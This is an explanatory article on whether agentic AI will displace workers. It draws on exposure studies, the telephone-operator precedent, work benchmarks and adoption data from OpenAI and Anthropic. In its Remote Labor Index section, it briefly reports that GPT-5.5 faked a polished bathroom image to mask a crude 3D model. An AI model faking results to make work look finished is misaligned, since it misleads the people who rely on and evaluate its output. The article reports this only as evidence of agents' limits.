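# Labor displacement from agentic AI systems

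## What OpenAI warned of in 2023, and how exposure to AI is measured

Labor displacement is the loss of work to automation, whether firms lay people off or stop hiring for work that machines now do. Economists have long studied it for factory machinery, robots and office computers. More recently, the question has come up for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and adapting to what they find, with limited direct supervision. A chatbot drafts a reply to a customer when a worker asks for one, while an agent could read the complaint, look up the order, issue the refund and leave only unusual cases for a manager.

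In December 2023, OpenAI, which builds agentic AI systems, published an early warning that these systems could displace a large number of workers. The warning appears in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. Most of the paper concerns safety and accountability, such as who is responsible when an agent buys a plane ticket to Japan for a user who wanted ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The paper discusses jobs in less than a page near the end, in section 5.2, and with more caveats than this summary includes.

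Shavit and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more "agentic" the better it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision." They break this into four components. Goal complexity is how hard the goals are and how wide a range of them the system can achieve. Environmental complexity includes long time spans, several parties and many tools. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. For example, a human customer-service representative is more adaptable than an automated line that follows fixed rules. Independent execution is how far the system can get without a person stepping in. They saw no clear line between agents and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, though they thought GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

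### Section 5.2, claim by claim

Shavit and colleagues write that agents will probably affect workers, jobs and productivity more than "static" AI systems do. Economists have found that automation tends to displace people who do routine work, meaning work that is repetitive and follows set procedures. Shavit and colleagues argue that agents widen the range of work that is routine enough for AI to assist or automate, because agents can adapt to unexpected conditions, gather context and adjust to a user's preferences. For example, a clerk who matches invoices to orders is doing routine work, but when an invoice has no order number, the clerk has to search old emails and write to the supplier. An agent that can do both could automate these exceptions too.

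The authors infer from this that agents may expose more jobs and tasks to both augmentation and automation. Augmentation means that AI makes workers more productive while they keep doing their jobs. The same technology could therefore raise productivity and growth and also displace many workers. Workers could lose out in two ways, according to the authors. An agent might fully automate a job, or it might make the worker's skills less rare, which leaves the job more precarious. In the second case, which a count of layoffs would miss, a translator or junior programmer keeps the job but has less bargaining power because anyone can now rent the same skill for a few dollars.

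OpenAI also saw possible gains from agents, which may improve education and help workers retrain for new jobs. Agents may also give individuals and small firms expertise that used to be scarce. OpenAI left open whether this would offset the advantages of large firms, which can afford to run more agents and own data to train them on.

People and firms will also differ in how well they can use agents, even when they start from similar positions. This is partly luck, because it depends on which capabilities become reliable first and whose work they fit. People without digital skills or access to the technology may fall behind, though agents could narrow that gap, as smartphones did for internet access. OpenAI concluded that sharing the benefits broadly may require active policy.

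The passage contains no forecast of how many jobs will disappear or when. It compares agents with less capable AI, not with earlier automation such as looms, industrial robots or spreadsheets. Elsewhere in the white paper, Shavit and colleagues write that the impacts of AI will "happen sooner" as systems become more agentic, but this too is a comparison between AI systems. Other people have made the stronger claim that agents will displace workers faster than earlier automation did.

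### How "GPTs are GPTs" rates a job

The white paper cites a single study for the idea that better AI systems expose more work. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023) estimates how much of the work in the US economy could be sped up by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Eloundou and Mishkin also contributed to the white paper. The study's title means that generative pre-trained transformers are general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine. Its precursor was OpenAI's *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models* (2022), in which Manning, Mishkin and colleagues called for, among other things, datasets that map job tasks to model capabilities.

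The measure is based on O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, such as cashing checks for a casino's patrons. For each task, the raters judged whether access to an LLM would cut the time a worker needs by at least half at equal quality. Equal quality meant that whoever received the result would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The raters had to assume a worker of average skill with a laptop, and a model that could handle about 2,000 words of input and had no information about the past year unless someone supplied it.

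Each task then got one of three labels:

- No exposure (E0): the LLM cannot halve the time at equal quality. Repairing factory equipment belongs here, as does anything that depends on a lot of contact in person.
- Direct exposure (E1): a chat window is enough. Examples are translating a text, summarizing a document of moderate length or writing code to a specification.
- Exposure through added software (E2): the LLM alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could. One example is a legal tool that searches all previous cases in an area and drafts research memos.

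(The raters recorded tasks that need image capabilities as E3, and the authors merged these into E2 for the analysis.)

The paper calls its 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. The researchers set it high partly because they expected real savings to fall short of their estimates.

The ratings depend on who made them, because they are judgments rather than timings of actual work. The authors labeled activities that clearly require physical work, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labeled the rest. The contractors knew the models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, a weakness the authors acknowledge. GPT-4 separately rated every task using a slightly reworded rubric. It agreed with the humans 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed. But two raters who each picked about 15% of tasks at random, roughly the share that both the humans and GPT-4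 picked, would agree about 75% of the time. Agreement was better for whole occupations, where errors on individual tasks partly cancel out.

To get from tasks to occupations, the authors computed three scores, which differ only in how much credit they give to software that someone would still have to build. Alpha counts only the directly exposed tasks, beta adds the E2 tasks at half weight, and zeta adds them at full weight. Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are directly exposed, four are exposed only with added software and four are not exposed. Then:

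- alpha = 2/10 = 0.2
- beta = (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.4
- zeta = (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6

This occupation has "more than half its tasks exposed" under zeta but not under the other two scores.

Estimates for the whole economy also depend on the measure used. The most quoted results of the 2023 paper, both based on beta, are that around 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected and about 19% could see at least half affected. The abstract of the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, leads instead with figures that correspond to alpha and zeta. LLMs used through a simple interface could affect more than half of the tasks in 1.8% of jobs (alpha), and complementary software raises that share to just over 46% (zeta). heise online's *Study*, a German news report on the *Science* paper, also gives a middle figure of 18.5%, close to the 19% from 2023.

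| Score | Weight on tasks that need added software | Ten-task example | Workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed, 2023 | Same measure for jobs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0 | 0.2 | 3% | 1.8% |
| Beta | 0.5 | 0.4 | 19% | 18.5% |
| Zeta | 1 | 0.6 | 49% | 46% |

The estimates hardly changed between the two versions. The 1.8% and 46% figures that appear in different articles come from the same ratings under different assumptions about software.

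Eloundou and colleagues found that about 15% of tasks were exposed to an LLM alone, and between 47% and 56% were exposed once software was built around it. The white paper by Shavit and colleagues draws on that gap when it likens greater agency to tool use, another improvement that exposes more work. The inference that agents will expose more tasks is reasonable, but it rests on analogy, because the study's raters in 2023 did not consider agents of the kind the white paper defines.

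The study also found that higher-wage occupations tend to be more exposed. Occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree had an average beta of 0.47 in the human ratings, compared with 0.10 for those that require no formal credential. Writing and programming skills are associated with high exposure. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, had no exposed tasks.

### What an exposure score leaves out

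In this literature, exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially. It is easily misread as the share of jobs that AI will take. For example, heise online rendered the 50% threshold as an "LLM takeover rate." The measure built by Eloundou and colleagues does not distinguish augmentation from displacement. They count prescribing allergy medication as exposed through added software, while noting that a human still has to make the final decision.

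In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, who host the economics podcast *Justified Posteriors*, Rock said that "exposure is not automation" and that the scores are not designed to predict wages or employment. He also doubted that sorting tasks into "augmented" and "automated" would be enough to predict them. A worker might automate a task she hates and spend the time on something better, or a tool might augment one person so well that she does the work of ten and the firm fires the other nine. The second case is augmentation at the task level but displacement at the firm level, and no rating of tasks can distinguish it from a case where all ten keep their jobs.

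A second problem is that the raters judged tasks one at a time. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether occupations break down fully into tasks, and that the analysis would be largely invalid if they do not. The problem is worse for agents, because they can also coordinate tasks. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a paralegal with 80% of tasks exposed, whose job looks safe because someone has to decide which clause to research first and when to call in a partner. An agent that takes the research goal, finds the cases, drafts the memo and checks the citations does much of that coordinating. The reasoning is sound, so task ratings can understate what agents will do.

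Exposure scores can also overstate how much of a job AI can do. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that a task list omits the tacit knowledge and relationships that hold a job together, so an occupation can look more automatable than it is. They also describe a replication by Yin and colleagues, who applied the 2023 rubric with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. Disagreement was greatest for supervisors and for occupations that mix mental and physical work. Because the scores depend so much on the choice of rater, they are an unreliable basis for estimating how many workers are at risk, though they may still help identify which kinds of work AI is likely to affect first.

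The difficulty remains when the rubric is updated for agents. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models re-rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks for a 2026 agent that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They then adjusted the ratings toward Anthropic's data on which tasks people actually use its Claude models for. If only direct exposure counts, they find more exposed workers than the 2023 study did. If added software also counts at half weight, as in beta, they find fewer. The first result is expected, because web search needed added software in the 2023 rubric but is built into a 2026 agent. The second is partly due to the adjustment, which favors the most cautious of the seven models. Mouchel and colleagues stress that no data can settle how much weight to give software that does not exist yet. That choice determines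 whether exposure appears to have risen or fallen since 2023.

Eloundou and colleagues don't predict when firms will build or adopt the software that most of the exposure depends on. Rock told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, that where LLMs need additional software, retraining and new ways of managing work, the effect on the labor market "will take a while." In the podcast interview, he guessed that it would probably take a few decades.

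## The case that agents will displace workers faster than earlier automation

Rock's guess of a few decades fits the history of automation. People who expect agents to displace workers sooner argue that the obstacles that slowed earlier machines will not slow software. The telephone switchboard is a good baseline because economists have traced when US cities automated it and what happened to the workers.

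### What happened to the telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board by hand. By the 1920s AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half of its workforce. Mechanical switching, which lets callers dial for themselves, dates from 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and completed the conversion in 1978.

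Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, give two main reasons for AT&T's delay in automating call switching. Switching affected almost everything else the company did, including billing, accounting and prices, so AT&T had to adapt the rest of the business before the machines were useful. The machines also paid off mainly in large cities, where the number of possible connections had become unmanageable. In small towns, AT&T waited until the technology improved or the town grew.

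AT&T's move to dial telephones was slow nationally but sudden in each city. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross report that 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Preparing an exchange for dial service took two or three years, but the switch took minutes. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

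The researchers tracked the operators by matching census records to family trees on a genealogy site, which let them follow women who had changed their names at marriage. Ten years later, operators from cities that had automated were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

Women who entered the labor market later did better. Their employment rate did not fall, because secretarial and restaurant work grew, and the limited wage data show no clear drop in pay. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had cut demand. Although AT&T's transition took almost 60 years, it still hurt the people whose own exchange switched over.

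### Why agents could spread faster

To automate the work of telephone operators, AT&T had to put machines in every exchange and a new telephone in every home. Agents run on computers that offices already own, and a developer can improve them for every customer at once with a software update.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study from OpenAI, similarly compare agents to electric power. Many factories at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came when they spread small motors around the floor and rearranged the work, which took decades, partly because it meant redesigning plants. Trying a new workflow with an agent is cheap by comparison. Johnston and colleagues therefore think new production methods may spread faster this time, though they add that the organizational changes are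 still emerging.

Cheap installation removes only one of the obstacles AT&T faced. The other was that switching depended on so much other work. Software that automates a single task has a similar limit, because a person still has to connect that task to the next one. For example, an insurance clerk might let a chatbot draft a letter, but she still checks the claim file, decides that a letter is needed and arranges the payment. On this argument, an agent that completes the whole chain of tasks takes over the connecting work too.

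In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar write that the coordinating work that seemed to protect the paralegal in their example is "now inside the agent's planning module." They also imagine agents that close a firm's monthly books at 80% of a bookkeeper's quality. If one reviewer can catch the errors of fifty such agents, the firm has little reason to move its bookkeepers to the other 20% of the work and an incentive to "eliminate the role and staff a small exception-handling team."

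Small gains in reliability matter a lot here, because errors accumulate along a chain. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. Over 50 steps:

- at 99% per step, 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so about 61% of chains succeed
- at 99.9% per step, 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95, so about 95% succeed

Out of 1,000 chains of steps, the less reliable agent fails about 395 and the more reliable agent fails about 49. The first leaves a lot of work for people to redo, while a small team could handle the second's failures. An improvement of less than one percentage point in reliability per step could therefore determine whether a firm still needs the role.

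The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, but agents can notice a failed step and try again. If the 99% agent caught and fixed half of its errors, it would complete about 78% of chains. The calculation also leaves out the work of finding the failures. If a bad result looks just like a good one, a person has to check all 1,000.

The arithmetic suggests that long chains could go from mostly failing to mostly working quite quickly, but evidence on individual tasks points to steadier progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found broad and continuous improvement, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. Long chains could still improve steeply, because steady gains on each step can produce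 a steep rise in the success rate of the whole chain.

### A score that assumes its own speed

Gupta and Kumar also try to estimate how soon whole occupations become vulnerable. For each task, they multiply three numbers between 0 and 1, and then average the results by the task's importance to the occupation:

- **Capability:** how well AI performs the abilities the occupation needs, based mostly on published benchmarks. Written comprehension gets 0.95 and manual dexterity 0.10.
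- **Workflow coverage:** whether an agent can do the task without handing it to a person. This starts at 1, and certain keywords reduce it. "Negotiate" takes off 25%, for example, and "diagnose" takes off 30%.
- **Adoption:** how far agents have spread in the region by a given year, according to an S-shaped curve.

A task with a capability of 0.8 that involves negotiating would score 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.84, or about 0.50, in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2027. In the paper, moderate risk for an occupation starts at 0.35 and high risk at 0.65. The paper projects that 93% of the 236 occupations it studied will reach moderate risk in the Bay Area by 2030, and that none will reach high risk.

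Much of the scoring depends on judgment. The keyword list misses many tasks that involve other people, such as consulting with customers to resolve complaints. Credit analysts, who have the joint highest score, get no deductions, but a broader list of phrases would lower the score on four of their eleven tasks. Judges have the same overall score as credit analysts. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that constitutional protections make judges unlikely to be displaced, and they describe their scores as upper bounds.

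The adoption curve is a bigger problem for estimating speed. The adoption multiplier applies equally to every task in a region, and most occupations sit close to the 0.35 threshold for moderate risk, so a modest change moves many of them across it. With slow adoption, the Bay Area multiplier for 2027 is about 0.69, and 2.5% of occupations reach moderate risk. That share rises to 71% under the paper's main assumption, where the multiplier is 0.84, and to 87% with fast adoption, where it is 0.89. The main assumption also uses a growth rate about six times the paper's own estimate from job-posting data. The paper helps explain how agents might displace a whole role, but it can't be evidence that this will happen quickly, because the speed is an input.

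### How much paid work agents can already do

Tests on real work are better evidence. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduces an OpenAI benchmark of the same name, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which resemble their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment customer, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. The AI system gets a prompt and sometimes reference files, and produces a single piece of work. Experts then compare it with a professional's version and pick the better one or declare a tie.

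When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat people on 47% of tasks, CoinGeek reported. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, and estimates that the average task takes a person about seven hours. Scores for the newest models are harder to find. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the public tasks on newer models, but ranks them against each other rather than against people.

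Agents do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from jobs that clients had paid people to do, such as animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

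In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 passes 15.8% of benchmark projects, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The best agent passed 2.5% when the benchmark launched less than eight months earlier. Some of the rise may come from better test conditions, since the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticize their drafts. The agents still failed most projects. On one floor plan project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and untextured.

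Agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took humans longer. If errors simply accumulated over a project, agents should have failed more often on the longer ones. The kind of work mattered more than length. Agents finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly. The 50-step calculation is therefore a poor way to predict which jobs agents will take first.

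Critics reply that neither test resembles a whole job. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes as one fixed prompt with everything the agent needs. Employees often have to find out what a client wants, search through disorganized files and change their approach after feedback. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, adds irrelevant files to tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. The best score on it in February 2026 was 30%. Brand and Burnham conclude that even top scores would mean people spend more time delegating and checking, and would not show that AI can do the whole job.

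More recent evidence supports them. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one employer with unusual work, so the result may not apply to an accounts department.

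The critics' point applies less to freelancers. A client who buys a logo or an animation is buying what the Remote Labor Index tests, and can switch to an agent without reorganizing a company. Price could still deter some clients. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, when the median project was worth only $200.

### How quickly people are adopting agents

Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Growth was fastest among people who are not software developers.

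Users are also giving Codex larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI model estimated these hours from the requests of a small sample of users, and the figures don't measure whether Codex completed the work.

OpenAI's own staff use Codex far more than its customers do:

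| June 2026 | Individual accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past four weeks | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of the text that Codex and ChatGPT produced | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

People who expect agents to displace workers quickly can point to how fast OpenAI adopted Codex internally. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% in early April, and then to roughly 75% within a month. If other firms followed the same path, they could change how they work in much less time than AT&T needed.

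But few settings favor adoption as much as OpenAI. Its staff know the models well, face no usage limits and had training sessions during the months when adoption grew rapidly. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, people would use it similarly wherever it was available. The large gap suggests that access to files, management and review procedures still hold most firms back, much as billing and accounting held back AT&T.

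Every figure in the study also comes from the company that sells the product, as Constantin (2026) stresses in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*. The study measures how much employees use AI, not how that use affects jobs. By June, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role was producing 13 times as much AI text as in November. Such an employee may have replaced a colleague, or may just be generating more drafts.

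### Who holds this view, and what they want done

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In May 2025, he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He suggested taxing AI companies' revenue, perhaps at 3%, and having the government redistribute the money.

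In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei returned to the forecast about entry-level jobs and argued that AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did and covers a much wider range of mental work. The second argument is the more serious challenge to the telephone precedent. Young women who could no longer become operators found work as typists and secretaries, jobs that dial switching could not do. A displaced bookkeeper who looks for similar office work may find that agents can do that too. How much this matters depends on whether new kinds of work appear that agents can't do, and no benchmark tests for that.

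More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, made a more cautious claim in a July 2026 open letter organized by Stanford University's digital economy lab. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes most of the letter's four sentences. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame." They list large-scale job displacement as a risk, alongside possible gains in living standards, and ask leaders to build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people. They give no number of jobs and do not predict mass displacement, so the letter supports Amodei's forecast less than its title suggests.

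OpenAI set out its proposals in April 2026 in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which is much longer than the page it gave to jobs in 2023. CADE's *OpenAI outlines policy proposals on economic and safety impacts of advanced AI* lists the main economic ideas. Workers would have a say in how employers deploy AI, and more people would get access to the technology. A public fund linked to AI-driven growth would spread the gains, and governments would adapt social protection to cope with disruption. The changes to social protection would probably matter most for workers in the position of the telephone operators, who lost out while later entrants found other jobs.

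## The case that work will be reorganized and employment will adjust slowly

Economists who expect a slower adjustment generally accept that AI speeds up individual tasks. They doubt that this will quickly eliminate jobs, partly because people still have to do the work around those tasks and partly because cheaper work can attract more customers. One of them, Peter McCrory of Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" so far, Fortune (2026) reported.

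### The work that stays slow

Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report, and an agent learns to do eight of those hours' work instantly. The other two hours take as long as before, so she can now write five reports in the time that one used to take. If AI removes a share *s* of the hours, output per worker rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*):

- at 50% of hours, output at most doubles
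- at 80%, it rises at most fivefold
- at 90%, it rises at most tenfold

The remaining work limits output, and improving the agent's share of the job cannot raise that limit. If the agent does its part ten times faster instead of instantly, a report takes 2.8 hours and output rises only 3.6-fold.

The analyst's time also becomes more valuable, because an extra hour of it now produces half a report instead of a tenth. McCrory made a similar point about Claude, which struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it. "Human oversight, direction and iteration is thus that much more valuable," he said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Even Amodei used the argument in May 2026, when he described how the last 10% of a job "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do." A month later, though, he warned that lasting job loss might be intrinsic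 to the technology.

But the bottleneck doesn't protect jobs by itself. If the firm's clients want no more reports than before, one analyst can do the work that five did. The argument for slow adjustment therefore holds only if productivity gains are well below the theoretical maximum or customers buy a lot more.

### More code, but not much more software

Software is a good place to test for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted agents early and the websites where they store code record each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest of these sites. The study combined GitHub's public records with data from its owner, Microsoft, on who used which AI tools. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, to autonomous agents.

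Developers often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of coding, which can make the tool look more useful than it is. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool. They took the non-adopter's output from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without leaving a public trace, and compared how output changed within each pair. They found very small effects when they used the same method on two coding tools that don't use AI.

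With all the AI tools combined, the gains shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing software:

| Stage of work | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

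Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the need for people to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewers, while at 0 the two have to grow together. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so extra code is of little use without extra review.

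When σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of code raises the next stage's output by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). Here θ is the percentage by which that output initially rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.8, then:

- at σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.2⁻¹ = 5
- at σ = 0.25, the limit is 0.2^(−1/3) ≈ 1.7

The formula assumes that people put no more effort into the later stage than before. Developers who use the time they save to review more code could do better than 1.7, just as the analyst reached a fivefold gain by spending all her time on what had been the two hours of slow work.

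A count of releases can also miss progress, because a developer who puts twice as many features into each release produces more without raising the count. The study covers only public projects. Its last adopters started in December 2025, so it predates the agents of late 2026. Demirer and colleagues accept that the constraint could loosen if newer tools write code that needs less review.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern inside companies. It followed 718 firms through March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and commits by 20%, but the number of work items that firms completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The items didn't seem to get bigger either, based on predictions of how long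 each would take an engineer. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code.

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but that total includes many people whose work coding agents don't touch. For engineers alone, they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so the results are consistent with a 10% cut in engineering jobs.

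### What happened to jobs at Anthropic

Few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer. Their data included personnel records, agent logs, calendars, internal messages and hiring managers' scorecards (Dominguez, 2026, *The Agent Workforce Kit*). They also interviewed 17 employees.

By August 2026, agents that employees directed were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The researchers added up the running time of the sessions, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that employees work 40 hours a week. Three agents running side by side for an hour count as three hours, so the figure doesn't mean that agents did six times as much work as people.

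Output rose, with engineers making commits at five times the rate of six months earlier and sales staff closing more deals. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. Adopters added much more code, and engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But the engineers weren't randomly assigned to use agents, and Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code may not mean better code or more business.

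The study supports the bottleneck argument. In interactive sessions, the agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the estimates by team as 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Instead of reading everything, employees build tools to monitor their agents or have one agent check another's work. They spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier.

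The hiring figures are less reassuring. Junior employees fell from 27% of technical hires in 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Over the past year the company tripled in size, and it hired more technical staff than before, although their share of all employees fell from 61% to 56%. If all these changes happened over the same period, the number of junior technical staff still grew by a factor of about 1.8:

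3 × (0.14 × 0.56) / (0.21 × 0.61) ≈ 1.8

At a company that hadn't grown, the same shift would have left about 40% fewer junior technical staff. Anthropic probably employs more junior workers than before, but very few employers triple in size in a year, so its experience is a worrying sign for junior workers elsewhere.

AI may not explain the whole shift. In April, only about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers told the company that they were hiring less because of AI. A majority did say that AI had changed the skills they were hiring for, and they now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says his company hires more people with long experience because the "returns on intuition" have risen. The bottleneck argument predicts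 this, but the gains go to people who already have the experience.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the agents and published the study shortly before an expected stock market listing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) reports that outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, objects that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. He also asks where senior engineers will come from if the industry stops hiring junior ones.

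Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing jobs around it. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they may not be typical.

Reduced hiring shrinks a workforce more slowly than layoffs, but a firm that loses 10% of its staff each year and replaces none of them has 59% of its original workforce after five years. Automation at AT&T mainly hurt operators who already had jobs, but agents may hurt new entrants first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, which would fit this pattern.

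### When cheaper work brings in more customers

If each worker can produce more, total employment depends on how much more customers buy. The White House's *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard argument that automation doesn't have to reduce employment, because making some steps of production cheaper can raise demand for the product and for related products.

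Suppose a law firm reviews 100 contracts a week, and each takes an hour. Agents halve the labor per contract, and the firm halves its price. The response depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies the number of contracts by 2^*e*. Each contract now needs half the labor, so employment changes by a factor of 2^*e* × ½, or 2^(*e* − 1):

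| Elasticity | Contracts per week | Hours of human work | Employment compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 1.41 |

Demand responds to price much more for some services than for others. Many families might buy more tutoring if it cost half as much, but few people would file more tax returns because filing became cheaper.

The calculation assumes that the price falls by the same percentage as the labor per contract. If labor is only 60% of the firm's costs and the other costs stay the same, halving the labor cost cuts the price by 30%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, employment would then fall by about 15%, and the firm would need an elasticity of about 1.9 to keep everyone. The firm might also keep some of the savings as profit. The elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant over a large price cut, because clients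 eventually have all the contract reviews they want.

Larger productivity gains make employment more sensitive to the elasticity of demand. If agents remove 80% of the labor needed per unit of output and the price falls by the same proportion, employment changes by a factor of 5^(*e* − 1), where *e* is the elasticity. An occupation would then shrink by more than half at an elasticity of 0.5 (a factor of about 0.45) and more than double at 1.5 (about 2.24).

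People who expect rapid displacement reply that agents may do the added work too. In the example with an elasticity of 1.5, the firm needs 141 hours of human work only if people spend half an hour on every contract. If agents handle the additional 183 contracts alone, people work 50 hours, half as many as at the start. Anthropic (2026) warns in its economic policy framework that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor." The demand argument therefore depends on the bottleneck argument, because more customers lead to more jobs only while each new order still requires human work.

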